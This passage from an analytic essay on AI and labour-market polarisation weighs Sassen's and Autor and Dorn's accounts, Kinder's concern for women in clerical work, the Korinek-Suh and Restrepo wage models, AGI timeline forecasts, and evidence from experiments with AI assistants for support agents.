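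Autor finds that movement between occupations explains only a small part of the growing pay gap between graduates and everyone else. AI could therefore eliminate clerical jobs without repeating the whole rise in inequality since 1980.

### How this differs from Sassen's mechanism

Sassen and the economists describe the same outcome, but they disagree about almost every step on the way to it.

| Step | Sassen | Autor and Dorn |
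|---|---|---|
| What starts the change | Companies spread across the world and need specialist firms to help run them | The price of computing falls |
| Why middle-wage jobs disappear | Factories leave, and the business services that replace them have fewer jobs in the middle | Computers take over routine tasks in industries that stay where they are |
| Why low-wage jobs grow | Professionals' firms and households buy more services | Former routine workers need jobs, and consumers in general buy more services |
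| Where it happens | Mainly in global cities | Wherever there was a lot of routine work |
| Who fills the low-wage jobs | Women and migrants, who have little bargaining power | People without degrees |

The two accounts predict different patterns of clerical job loss. If the shift from manufacturing to services destroyed middle-wage jobs, most of the loss should come from people moving between industries. If computers were the cause, banks, hospitals and factories should all have cut their clerks. Autor and colleagues found that after 1970 most of the American shift away from routine tasks happened within industries. Goos and Manning found the same for routine clerical jobs in Britain between 1979 and 1999. The move to services added clerical jobs, because service firms employ more clerks, but cuts within industries outweighed the gain.

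Sassen's emphasis on changing sectors better explains job changes across the rest of the wage scale. British craft workers and machine operators lost jobs both because factories closed and because the remaining factories needed fewer of them. Low-paid service jobs grew partly because services expanded at the expense of manufacturing. Goos and Manning explain this using an idea from the economist William Baumol. Productivity rises faster in a car factory than in a care home, so over time a larger share of workers has to work in care homes.

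The prediction that AI will shrink the middle of the labour market takes its mechanism from economists and only its outcome from Sassen. AI could reduce the number of people who process an insurance company's claims even if the company stays in the same city and is not replaced by a consultancy. Nor does the prediction depend on rich professionals hiring nannies, since in Autor and Dorn's model it is enough for any consumers to spend more on services. This makes the prediction stronger in one respect, because the evidence that professionals' spending creates low-paid work is weak. But it also means that Sassen's findings about New York or London are not evidence that AI will have the same effect. The relevant evidence is what happened to clerical workers when earlier office technology arrived.

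However, the economists' mechanism applied only to routine tasks, which in 2003 meant tasks for which someone could write out the rules. AI has removed that limit because it learns from examples instead. Autor, Levy and Murnane mention software that learns to recognise patterns, but only in a footnote, which describes it as still under development and as having played little part so far. Earlier software could post a payment to an account but could not answer a confused customer who asked where the payment had gone, and people kept the jobs that depended on answering such questions. AI can now do much of both kinds of work.

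### Kinder's warning about women without degrees

In *The Invisible Disruption* (2026), Molly Kinder, a former researcher at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, fears that AI could harm women without degrees as the loss of factories harmed men without them. Nearly 19 million Americans work in office and administrative support, the country's largest occupational group. Just under three in four are women, and a little under 60 per cent have a high school diploma or at most a year of college.

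A bookkeeper earns a median of about $49,000 a year and a cashier about $32,000, so a woman forced to move from the first job to the second would lose roughly a third of her pay. She would also lose regular weekday hours and the chance to win promotion through experience. Cashiers stand all day, often learn their shifts at the last minute and have almost no chance of promotion. One woman Kinder interviewed had started in a typing pool and worked her way up to office administrator over 45 years. She did not think she could have supported herself after her divorce as a waitress or a home care worker.

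The cashier may not be the best comparison, since cashiers' jobs are disappearing as well. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupations with the largest job declines* projects a loss of 200,600 cashier jobs between 2025 and 2035, the largest decline of any occupation. The growth is in care work, where the bureau expects 847,300 more jobs for home health and personal care aides, according to Axios' *The top-growing jobs in the country* (2026). The home care workers Kinder has interviewed had rationed medicine and gone without stable housing. A former bookkeeper is therefore more likely to find a job in someone's home than at a checkout, but her prospects may be no better there.

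The parallel with factories is also imperfect because a plant closure can take away a town's main employer in one day, while offices across the country lose clerks one at a time. Kinder sees this mainly as a reason politicians ignore the problem. Federal help for workers displaced by trade, for instance, was designed around manufacturing and left clerical workers out. But a thinly spread loss should also do less damage to any one place. Nearly 40 per cent of American office workers are over 55, so employers can cut many posts by not replacing people who retire. That protects the women who have these jobs now but leaves fewer jobs for the women who would have replaced them.

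Fewer openings would also break up routes to promotion, much as Sassen describes for large companies. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Forget coders. The real AI threat is in the back office* (2026), a reprint from the New York Times, researchers Mark Muro and Justin Heck describe "gateway" jobs between entry-level work and a stable career. A receptionist might move into customer service for slightly more money, and from there into human resources or management. If AI does customer service, she may stay a receptionist even if there are vacancies further up.

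### Office employment before and after the arrival of AI

One objection to Kinder is that clerical work has been declining for half a century, so AI can hardly be the cause. The record supports this. Around 1970 nearly a third of working women in the United States had clerical jobs, and by 2023 that share had halved. In *The CEO who vowed to 'fire anyone who doesn't use AI'*, Savage (2026) reports for the Associated Press that the number of secretaries and administrative assistants fell from about 3.5 million in 2004 to 2.1 million in 2024. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, near the end of that period. Emily Rolen, an economist at the Bureau of Labor Statistics, attributes the trend to technologies that made office workers more productive, such as word processing, transcription software and scheduling tools.

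More recent figures are harder to interpret. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* reports that employment in finance, insurance, information and professional and business services peaked in November 2022 and has since fallen by 1.9 per cent, while other private employment has risen by 4.1 per cent. These sectors used to add an average of 569,000 jobs a year, but over the last three years they have lost 191,000 a year despite solid economic growth. Gad Levanon, the economist who compiled the figures, thinks the decline began for other reasons, although its timing seems to point to AI. In his account, firms hired too many people after the pandemic, cut back in 2023 and then found ways to manage with fewer staff. They have only recently been able to use AI, or expect to use it, to cut further. The sectors also employ many graduates, so the figures do not show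 what is happening to clerks in particular.

The signs of this among clerks are still faint. Unemployment among American office and administrative workers rose from 3.6 per cent in June 2025 to 4 per cent in June 2026 but remained below the rate for all workers. A recruiter in The Irish Times' *Women at the sharp end as AI takes over administrative roles* (2026) says that big companies have let administrative staff go in anticipation of what AI will do. The Philadelphia Inquirer's story calls Kinder's scenario "a fear, not a forecast", which is a fair description of the evidence so far.

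The Bureau of Labor Statistics forecasts a milder shift in the same direction. It expects office and administrative support to lose 752,100 jobs by 2035, a fall of 4 per cent and, as Fortune (2026) notes, the largest in number for any major occupational group. It expects total employment to grow by 3.5 per cent, with 926,700 more jobs in professional, scientific and technical services and a large increase in care work. More professionals, fewer clerks and more carers would look much like polarisation, although the loss of cashiers shows that not every low-paid occupation gains. A decline of 4 per cent in ten years would also be slower than the one secretaries have already been through, but office jobs may disappear faster than forecast, given how fast AI is improving.

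Middle-wage jobs have also tended to disappear in bursts. Autor reports that American employment in sales, office and administrative jobs fell by 8 per cent between 2007 and 2009, during the financial crisis, but hardly changed in professional jobs or low-paid services. If AI follows the same pattern, its effect on clerks could stay small until the next recession.

The objection is right about the past, but it does not refute the prediction. Kinder argues that AI will speed up an old process, and the age of that process is evidence that the mechanism is real. She still has to show that women will cope less well this time. She argues that they had three ways out during the long decline in office work, and that AI threatens to close at least two of them.

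Some women stayed in the office but moved from paperwork to serving customers. As typing pools disappeared, the number of customer service representatives grew from almost none in the 1950s to nearly 3 million. Chatbots now do part of that work, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 141,800 fewer such jobs by 2035. This may be the best sign in the office employment figures that AI differs from earlier software, because AI would turn a growing occupation into a shrinking one. But the projected fall is only about 5 per cent, and new technology has often increased the number of customers who need help.

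Other women went to college in record numbers and entered the professions. Eliza Forsythe, a University of Illinois economist who has studied the office automation of past decades, told the New York Times that college-educated women gained employment without losing pay. Women without degrees more often ended up in retail, hospitality and the worse-paid parts of health care. Kinder expects AI to put pressure on the professions too, including accounting, human resources and other fields that many women entered after secretarial work declined.

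Health care is the remaining alternative to office work. It took in millions of women at every level, from medical assistants to doctors, and should keep growing. But Kinder doubts that one sector can absorb everyone, and many of its new jobs are among the worst paid. Forsythe is more cautious about the whole prediction because AI, like earlier technologies, will probably create occupations that nobody can name yet.

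Only some of Kinder's reasons lead to polarisation. If AI takes over customer service while the professions keep growing, women with degrees will mostly move up and women without them will mostly move down, as they did after 1980. This would repeat Autor and Dorn's pattern, perhaps faster. If AI also blocks entry to the professions, displaced clerks would be even worse off, but employment would no longer be growing at the top.

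## The view that AI removes professional work as well

Sassen's account and Autor and Dorn's both depend on professionals doing well. In Sassen's, professionals' firms and households hire the cleaners and nannies, while in Autor and Dorn's, cheap computing makes graduates more productive. If AI instead displaces lawyers and analysts as earlier software displaced bookkeepers, employment could shrink at the top as well as in the middle, which would not be polarisation.

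AI learns from examples, so nobody has to put professional judgement into rules for it. It can learn to read chest scans from a large number of scans and a record of which patients turned out to be ill. Contracts, market analyses and computer programs can also serve as examples. Professionals may be unusually easy to learn from because they write so much down.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, therefore rank tasks by how much computing a machine needs to perform them, whether or not anyone could write out the rules. This ranking differs from people's sense of what is difficult. A basic computer adds two numbers in one operation, while a human brain needs the equivalent of billions. Walking over uneven ground is effortless for most people but takes a machine a great deal of computing. Work that requires years of university may therefore take less computing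 to automate than work almost anyone can do. However, Korinek and Suh do not think physical work is safe for long, because robotics is advancing too.

High pay also gives employers a reason to automate the best-paid work first. The best-known lawyers often bill more than $1,000 an hour, as Tawil (2026) notes in *The AI Labor Debate*, and saving an hour of their work pays for far more computing than saving an hour of cleaning. The people Tawil calls "the alarmed" add that AI is improving in many fields at once. An analyst who lost a job in banking could once have tried consulting, but AI can now do much of a consultant's work too.

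### Korinek and Suh's four scenarios

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can perform every task people can. Korinek and Suh model the approach to AGI by splitting jobs into very small tasks. Teaching economics, for instance, includes recalling theories, preparing slides and noticing from students' faces that they are confused. A frontier separates the tasks that either machines or people can do from those that only people can do, and it moves steadily towards tasks that need more computing. The tasks are complements, so plenty of one cannot easily make up for a shortage of another.

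Automation helps workers at first, because the tasks that only people can do become the scarce ingredient. But as the frontier advances, the same number of people crowd into fewer tasks. Labour stays scarcer than capital only while

K/L > Φ/(1 − Φ)

Here K and L are the amounts of capital and labour, and Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do. With equal amounts of capital and labour, the turning point comes when machines can do half of all tasks. With ten times as much capital as labour, it comes when they can do 10/11 of them, or about 91 per cent. Beyond the turning point, some people have to do work that machines do equally well, and everyone earns what a machine would.

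Wages start to fall before the turning point, and they can fall fast. In one illustration with ten times as much capital as labour, wages rise until machines can do about 80 per cent of tasks. They then fall by about 85 per cent as the share of tasks machines can do grows from 83 to 91 per cent. If professions behave like this economy, a decade of rising pay for lawyers would be weak evidence that lawyers are safe.

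More capital makes the remaining human tasks scarcer, so the outcome also depends on whether investment keeps up with automation. Korinek and Suh simulate four cases:

| Scenario | How fast machines take over tasks | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | About 1% of the remaining human tasks each year, without end | They grow roughly in line with output, at about 2% a year |
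| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before machines can do everything |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks within a few years, then a long tail of hard ones | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

Korinek and Suh assumed the periods of 5 and 20 years, taking them from a 2023 estimate by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. With their parameter values, wages in both AGI scenarios end up almost two-thirds below their starting level, while output eventually grows by 18 per cent a year. Of the four scenarios, the bout of automation is closest to a world in which AI quickly learns office and professional work but little else. Wages recover in that scenario because some tasks still cannot be automated and investment catches up.

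With the same values, wages grow fastest in the long run when machines take over about 9 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year, and collapse when the rate exceeds about 18 per cent. These figures are not reliable estimates for a real economy, but they show why the speed of automation matters as well as its extent. When Korinek and Suh add a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual. When they assume that AI speeds up research, wages can recover after a collapse, because better technology makes everyone more productive.

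The main model treats all workers as identical, so it cannot be used to predict which of them would lose most. In an extension, each worker has a limit to the complexity of the tasks they can perform. People whose limit lies behind the frontier earn only what it would cost to use a machine instead, while a shrinking group of "superstars" beyond it earns more and more. The model ranks tasks by how difficult they are for machines, so the superstars would not necessarily be surgeons or leading barristers, and a roofer's work might be automated later than a tax lawyer's.

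### Restrepo's ceiling on wages

In *We Won’t be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) asks what wages would be once AGI exists and computing power is abundant. Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on an advisory council of the AI company Anthropic, calls work "bottleneck" if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it. Likely examples are energy production, logistics and science. Other work is "supplementary", and may include hospitality, crafts, customer support and judging in court. Because computing power grows without limit in the model while the number of people does not, AI must eventually perform every kind of bottleneck work, although people may still do some of it too.

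At that point a worker is worth the computing power that he or she saves. Restrepo's limit is

W = A × C

where W is the wage, C is the computing power needed to replace the worker, and A is the value of what one unit of that power could produce elsewhere. Suppose that AI needs 10 units to do an hour of a lawyer's work, and that each unit could otherwise produce $4 worth of something else. The lawyer can then earn $40 an hour. A client would turn down a lawyer who asked for $150 and use AI, while a lawyer who asked for $30 would be a bargain, and competing clients would push the rate up to $40.

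Suppose that 100 such lawyers are the entire workforce of an economy with another 1,500 units of computing power. Each hour the economy produces 4 × (1,500 + 1,000), or $10,000, of which the lawyers receive $4,000, or 40 per cent. If computing power then grows tenfold, output rises to $64,000 an hour. The lawyers still receive $4,000, so they are no poorer, but they gain nothing from the growth and their share falls to about 6 per cent.

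C depends on the hardest work a person can do. If the lawyers could also argue in court, and AI needed 25 units for an hour of that, they could earn $100. The ceiling stays above zero only because Restrepo assumes that AI's efficiency eventually stops improving. If AI improved until it needed 5 units for the original work instead of 10, the $40 would fall to $20.

The drop from $150 to $40 is the loss of what Restrepo calls a scarcity premium, the extra pay people earn while no other person or machine can do their work. How suddenly pay falls depends on what limits automation. If AI can already do a job but computing power is scarce, wages adjust gradually. If computing power is plentiful but a working algorithm is missing, pay can fall abruptly once AI can do the last of a profession's tasks.

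Computing power may well be the constraint for some time. Restrepo cites estimates of about 10²¹ operations a second for all the world's computers and 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ for one human brain, which would make the computers equal to at most 100,000 brains. But the figure for computers is a few years old, and AI may need much less computing than a brain to do the same work.

Restrepo also concludes that workers as a group would earn more than before AGI, which seems to contradict Korinek and Suh. He argues that some workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so their labour cannot be worth less than that outside it. But he starts from an economy with no computing power, whereas Korinek and Suh start from one in which machines already do 61 per cent of tasks and wages are much higher as a result. In their model, wages collapse from that higher level. Restrepo also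 accepts that his argument can fail if the zone has to compete for land or energy, so it gives limited assurance that professionals would keep earning what they earn today.

### Three shapes other than polarisation

Together, the two models suggest several ways the labour market could change if AI replaced professionals, though neither predicts how many people would work in each occupation.

AI could shrink the professional tier while the low-wage tier survives. In Restrepo's model, people keep doing supplementary work because so many can do it that their pay is too low to justify using scarce computing power. If a robot cleaner cost $50 an hour to run and a human one $15, the human would keep the job, with little prospect of a raise. In the hypothetical city with 20 high-wage, 60 middle-wage and 20 low-wage workers, suppose AI removes 8 professional jobs and 10 clerical ones. If all 18 people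 find low-paid work, the city ends up with 12, 50 and 38, which is proletarianisation in Hamnett's terms. If none do, the low-wage tier stays at 20 and the main change is unemployment. The low-wage tier might also shrink, since professionals who lose their jobs stop paying for cleaners and restaurants.

The wage scale could instead compress while everyone kept the same occupation. If the lawyer's pay fell from $150 an hour to $40, the lawyer would earn less than three times as much as the cleaner instead of ten times as much. A study that counted jobs in each occupation would find no change. The number of professionals could even grow while their pay fell, and a researcher who looked only at job titles would then report professionalisation.

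The remaining possibility is a small group of owners above everyone else. In the example of the 100 lawyers, the income they do not receive goes to whoever owns the computers. This divides capital from labour, because people's income depends on what they own rather than what they can do. A retired cleaner and a surgeon would collect the same return on each share in a data centre, and a lawyer without shares would collect nothing, however skilled. Sassen's high-wage tier, by contrast, consists of people with jobs. Employment statistics would not cover owners who do not work.

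Law and politics would affect how small the group of owners is as much as technology would. Restrepo suggests that governments could use the gains to pay everyone an income, or could treat computing power as a public resource, like land, and share out the returns.

McGurk and Khachaturov (2026), in *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets*, predict a "barbell" that sounds more like Sassen's split, with the owners of AI infrastructure at one end and people whose customers pay extra because a human did the work at the other. But they are describing the distribution of income rather than jobs, and they expect the well-paid human end to employ few people. They also doubt that care workers, many of them women and migrants, would receive the extra money.

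### Pay in Beijing and hiring in the United States

If AI compresses the wage scale, the effect should appear first in the pay of the most exposed professionals. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing*, looked for this effect in almost 5 million job advertisements from 2018 to 2024. They used five AI models to rate the exposure of 1,605 occupations and calculated the average exposure of jobs in each of 1,383 neighbourhoods. They compared how advertised pay changed in more and less exposed neighbourhoods after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They used each neighbourhood's 2018 exposure so that employers' later reactions to AI could not affect the measure.

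For each standard deviation of extra exposure, advertised pay in 2023 and 2024 was about 13 per cent lower than it would have been if pay across neighbourhoods had kept moving in parallel. The estimate hardly changed when He and colleagues allowed for China's crackdown on technology companies, the recovery from the pandemic and the property slump. They also randomly shuffled the exposure scores among neighbourhoods 500 times, and only two shuffles produced a more extreme result.

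Meanwhile, high-skill jobs made up a growing share of the advertisements in exposed neighbourhoods. This fits poorly with a shrinking professional tier and better with compression. He and his colleagues call it a "high-skill trap" and offer two explanations. AI may let less skilled people do work that once required an expert, and too many graduates may be competing for the expert work that remains.

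The evidence that AI caused the fall is weaker than the headline figure suggests. Pay in the most exposed neighbourhoods peaked in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The estimated effect for 2024 is smaller than for 2023 and not statistically significant. The results of the strictest tests of the two explanations are not significant either. A separate estimate, based on each neighbourhood's mix of industries, also indicates a fall, but it fails a check for differences in pay trends before ChatGPT's release. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in mainland China, so the release marks the start of a general AI boom more than the date when Beijing's employers began to use ChatGPT.

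The data also describe neighbourhoods and job advertisements rather than individual workers. If technology firms in Zhongguancun, the city's main technology district, advertised fewer senior posts, average advertised pay there would fall even if nobody's salary did. Because jobs exposed to AI cluster in the technology and finance districts, statistical controls may not fully separate the effects of AI from those of other troubles in those industries. The study gives fairly good evidence that pay weakened where professionals work, but only suggestive evidence that AI was the reason.

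American evidence has a similar gap. Quartz reports that 21 per cent of job-seeking graduates from Duke University's business school were still looking for work after three months, up from 5 per cent in 2019. At Georgetown the figure rose from 8 to 25 per cent. Daniel Keum, a Columbia Business School professor, thinks AI also weakens professionals' bargaining power. Keum imagines a law associate who could once demand 20 per cent of what they billed and now has to accept 10. Employers can also reduce pay without cutting salaries, by trimming bonuses and health cover or adding duties. But the former Glassdoor economist Aaron Terrazas says there is "not yet a smoking gun", and visa rules, high interest rates and overhiring after the pandemic could all have hurt business-school graduates.

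The shift of income towards capital also began before AI could have caused it. Quartz puts labour's share of American GDP at 56 per cent in 2024, almost 10 percentage points below its peak around 1970. AI could speed up that decline.

### When AI might match top experts

The models do not specify when any of this would happen, and forecasters disagree by more than a decade. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, on 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They also expect AI to outperform the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development.

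Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, that Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR considers any figure from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI itself accounts for a 1.7-fold speed-up, which had less than a 4 per cent chance in even their most aggressive earlier model. They think the speed-up could grow as better AI does more of the research that improves AI.

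The group changed its mind quickly. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had written in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had hardly moved. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had also estimated, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, that progress in 2025 was about 65 per cent as fast as the group's well-known scenario, *AI 2027*, had predicted, a figure they later revised to about 75 per cent. They deserve credit for publishing this, but a forecast that changes so much because of one new estimate could change back.

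Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median forecast of 2040 for full automation. Patel (2026) contrasts his view with that of Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a podcast from 27 November. Erdil doubts that AI can keep improving itself by many orders of magnitude with a fixed stock of computers and roughly fixed data, and thinks there is still too little evidence that it can.

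The gap between 2027 and 2040 exaggerates the disagreement, because full automation is a more demanding milestone than automating white-collar work. A closer comparison is the chance that an explosion in AI progress will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, which Erdil puts at about 20 per cent and Kokotajlo at above 50. Even a 20 per cent chance within about two years is high for anyone choosing a profession. The time between the two milestones also matters for the labour market, because if AI could do office work long before robots could do cleaning, professionals could lose their advantage while much of the low-wage tier kept working.

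These are forecasts of what AI will be able to do, and employment may take longer to respond. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. Even Dwarkesh Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, thinks it "totally wrong" to conclude that a system like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel says such models still lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive.

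### Cheaper services and the tasks that remain

Critics of the whole prediction point out that people buy more of a service when it gets cheaper. Suppose a firm's 10 lawyers draft 1,000 contracts a year, and AI lets each draft twice as many at half the price. The firm needs 15 lawyers if clients want 3,000 contracts, but only 8 if they want 1,600. Many people who cannot afford legal or medical advice today would probably buy it at a lower price, but a company needs only one annual audit at any price.

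Tawil illustrates the case of fixed demand with a shop that replaces four cashiers with four checkout kiosks and one person to watch over them. Productivity rises, but customers do not buy enough extra groceries to bring the other three jobs back. Similarly, hand-weavers' wages and employment fell sharply in the nineteenth century as mechanised looms spread.

Higher demand for a service helps professionals only while they are still needed to provide it. If AI drafts contracts but lawyers have to negotiate them, three times as many contracts means more work for lawyers. If AI can do both, the extra contracts require more computing power instead, and Restrepo's ceiling on lawyers' pay stays the same.

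Much therefore depends on the tasks that AI cannot do, which may become more valuable as other tasks get cheaper. Korinek and Suh's model only partly supports this reply. When the amount of capital is fixed, wages rise at first but start to fall once too many people crowd into the remaining tasks, even though machines still cannot do them. Korinek and Suh also consider "nostalgic jobs", such as those of priests and judges, which a society might reserve for people even if machines could do them. With enough such jobs, wages could keep growing after full automation became possible.

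McGurk and Khachaturov see lasting value in a therapist's chosen attention and in a doctor's responsibility for a mistake, which licensing laws partly protect. Restrepo doubts that the human touch is irreplaceable. He asks whether a patient would still insist on a human if an AI therapist knew them perfectly, was always available and never got tired. Some patients surely would. McGurk and Khachaturov point out that people already pay more for pottery labelled "handmade", but concede that such a market may support few livelihoods even where prices are high.

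## The view that AI could restore middle-wage work

David Autor, whose research helped to explain how computers reduced middle-wage work, thinks that people with less formal training could take on some of the work of doctors and lawyers. In *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs*, Autor (2024) argues that AI could guide them through decisions that only highly paid experts make now. That would create decent jobs between the professions and the low-wage tier. He presents this as something AI makes possible, "not a forecast".

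His argument starts from the effect of scarcity on pay. Air traffic controllers and crossing guards both prevent collisions, but in 2022 the median American controller earned $132,250 and the median crossing guard $33,380. Most controllers could work as crossing guards, but hardly any crossing guards could direct aircraft, and this shortage of qualified people keeps controllers' pay high.

In twentieth-century factories and offices, many people without degrees also had scarce skills. Typists, bookkeepers and machine operators could read, calculate and follow exact procedures, a combination Autor calls "mass expertise". Computers took over those procedures and made graduates more productive. Autor thinks AI could reverse this by helping people make decisions they lack the experience to make alone. His examples range from contract law to teaching calculus.

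### The case of nurse practitioners

Autor's main example, the nurse practitioner, predates modern AI. Nurse practitioners are registered nurses with an extra master's degree who can diagnose patients, interpret tests and prescribe drugs, all of which used to be doctors' work. Between 2011 and 2022 their number in the United States nearly tripled to about 224,000, and their median salary reached $125,900.

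Technology played only a supporting part in the rise of nurse practitioners. In the early 1960s a group of doctors and nurses saw that there were too few primary care doctors and that nurses could do more than the rules allowed. They had to set up courses, develop certification and change the regulations on medical practice, against fierce opposition from the American Medical Association. Electronic records later helped nurse practitioners make better decisions, and Autor thinks AI could widen the range of cases they handle.

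Autor and Neil Thompson, his colleague at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, have since extended the example in *Beyond Job Displacement*. They suggest that if AI can diagnose complex conditions, doctors' pay may fall as they lose their monopoly on diagnosis. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants could earn more if the law lets them take on the work. Rural areas that struggle to attract specialists could get better care.

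Such a change would restore middle-wage work by moving people in the opposite direction from computerisation, which sent former clerks into cleaning and care work. Suppose the hypothetical city has already polarised, with 25 high-wage, 50 middle-wage and 25 low-wage workers. Clinics, law firms and colleges then create eight middle-wage posts for people who do part of an expert's job with AI's help. If five recruits come from low-wage jobs and three are professionals who have lost their posts, the city ends up with 22 high-wage, 58 middle-wage and 20 low-wage workers. Employers of cleaners would have fewer applicants and might have to pay more. Expert services such as health care could also become cheaper. By one estimate Autor cites, American health care prices have risen by about 200 per cent relative to household incomes in four decades.

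However, nurse practitioners are weak evidence for a change on this scale. They need a master's degree, and their pay is close to an air traffic controller's. Their success shows that work can move from doctors to other people who were already well educated. Autor gives no comparable example for the roughly 60 per cent of American adults without a bachelor's degree.

### How automation changes who can do a job

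Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, offer a more general theory of when automation opens an occupation to new people. Economists have usually expected two occupations with equally routine work to fare about equally when computers arrive. Autor and Thompson think the result depends on the tasks that are left. Their argument runs as follows:

1. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, and some need more expertise than others. Whoever does the job must be able to do every task in the bundle that machines cannot.
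2. People with more expertise can do the tasks of people with less, but not the other way round.
3. If machines take over the simpler tasks, workers spend more of their time on the difficult ones. Each produces more and nobody new qualifies, so pay rises and employment falls relative to other occupations.
4. If machines take over the expert tasks, people who could not do those tasks can now enter. Employment rises and pay falls, again relative to other occupations.

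In the formal version, a worker's expertise e and an occupation's most difficult task φ both lie between 0 and 1, and machines can do every expert task up to a level I. The worker can enter the occupation if

φ ≤ max(e, I)

A worker with expertise of 0.3 cannot enter an occupation whose hardest task is at 0.6 while machines can do tasks only up to 0.5. Pay in that occupation rises because machines are doing more of the supporting work. When machines reach 0.6, anyone can enter, and pay drops at once to the level of every other job that needs no expertise. The newcomers gain a little and the former experts lose. People in an occupation whose hardest task is at 0.8 also gain, since they get more help from machines and no new competitors. In this model, automation always raises total output but always makes somebody worse off.

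This version has no equivalent of the nurse practitioner. Machines take over expert tasks in order from easiest to hardest, so by the time an occupation opens to non-experts, only tasks that anyone can do remain, such as greeting customers or boxing light goods. To create a middle-wage job, AI would have to take the hardest tasks and leave others that still require some training. For example, if AI took over diagnosis and the rest of a $120-an-hour doctor's job needed a nurse's skills, the pay might settle at $60 an hour instead of $20. Autor and Thompson note that their framework allows machines to take tasks in a different order, but they do not analyse this case.

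### Accounting clerks and inventory clerks

Two office occupations illustrate the theory. Both did a lot of routine work in 1980, and computers took over much of it.

| | Accounting clerks | Inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Employment in 1980 | 1.62 million | 0.54 million |
| Employment in 2018 | 1.11 million | 1.48 million |
| Change in employment | −32% | +175% |
| Average hourly pay in 1980, adjusted for inflation | $13.07 | $14.30 |
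| Average hourly pay in 2018, adjusted for inflation | $18.17 | $12.43 |
| Change in pay | +39% | −13% |

Accounting software took over filing and basic arithmetic and left accounting clerks to solve problems, such as finding out why two sets of records disagree. Tracking and pricing had been the demanding part of an inventory clerk's job, but inventory systems and handheld scanners took these over, and counting and stocking remained. Inventory clerks earned slightly more than accounting clerks in 1980 but about a third less by 2018.

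This is not an encouraging precedent for the middle of the labour market. The occupation that became easier to enter gained more than 900,000 workers but its pay fell, while the occupation whose pay rose lost half a million jobs.

The figures may also have other explanations. Average pay among accounting clerks could have risen because the worst-paid clerks left, without a raise for anyone who stayed. Autor and Thompson think that, across all occupations, both the mix of workers and the pay of a given worker changed, but they cannot confidently separate the two effects. They also acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may have fallen because firms needed a limited amount of bookkeeping, not because few people were skilled enough to do it. The growth of online shopping would probably have created many warehouse jobs regardless of any change in the skills they required.

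Autor and Thompson therefore tested the theory on 303 American occupations between 1980 and 2018. They measured expertise by the vocabulary in official descriptions of each occupation's tasks from 1977 and 2018. A word counts as expert if it is rare in ordinary writing and appears mostly in one field, as "elasticity" does in economics. A one-standard-deviation rise in required expertise predicts an 18 per cent rise in pay, and a rise of a tenth of a standard deviation predicts a fall in employment of about 5 per cent. Both results are in the direction the theory predicts, so it describes a real influence on jobs. But changes in expertise alone account for less than 4 per cent of the variation in pay growth between occupations and about 2 per cent of the variation in employment growth, which is too little to base career advice on.

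A stricter test uses only the changes that automating routine tasks should have caused. As the theory predicts, pay fell where routine tasks had been the expert part of a job and rose where they had been the supporting part. But the predicted effect on employment appears clearly only after Autor and Thompson leave out four occupations whose employment collapsed, including telephone operators and textile machine operators. They concede that these cases contradict their model, which assumes that machines never take over all of a job's tasks. Since AI can do a growing share of office tasks, the four exceptions may be more relevant to its effects than the other occupations.

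### Experiments in which weaker workers gained most

Some early evidence that AI might spread expertise came from customer support. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 support agents for a large American company that sells business software. An assistant built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, followed the agents' chats with customers and suggested replies, which they could edit or ignore. The company gave agents the tool at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those who did not yet have it.

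Agents with the assistant resolved 15 per cent more problems an hour on average. The gain was 30 per cent among less skilled and less experienced agents, and agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as those with more than six months' experience who did not. The most skilled agents became only slightly faster, and the quality of their conversations fell a little.

The assistant seems to have passed on the habits of good agents, because weaker agents began to write more like stronger ones. Some also learned from it, since agents who had used it still worked faster during outages than they had before it was introduced.

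Other early experiments gave similar results. In one that Autor cites, the economists Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave ChatGPT to half of a group of professionals for writing tasks. Those who had it finished 40 per cent faster, and the weakest writers among them did about as well as the median writer without it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention comparable findings for law students and management consultants.

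A newer experiment raises doubts about what such gains mean. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with the Chinese company Alibaba, which randomly gave some support agents on its shopping site Taobao an assistant that diagnosed customers' problems and proposed solutions. Chats became shorter and customers gave higher ratings, with the largest improvements among weaker agents. But customers were just as likely as before to come back with the same problem within three days, so the agents had not become noticeably better at solving problems.

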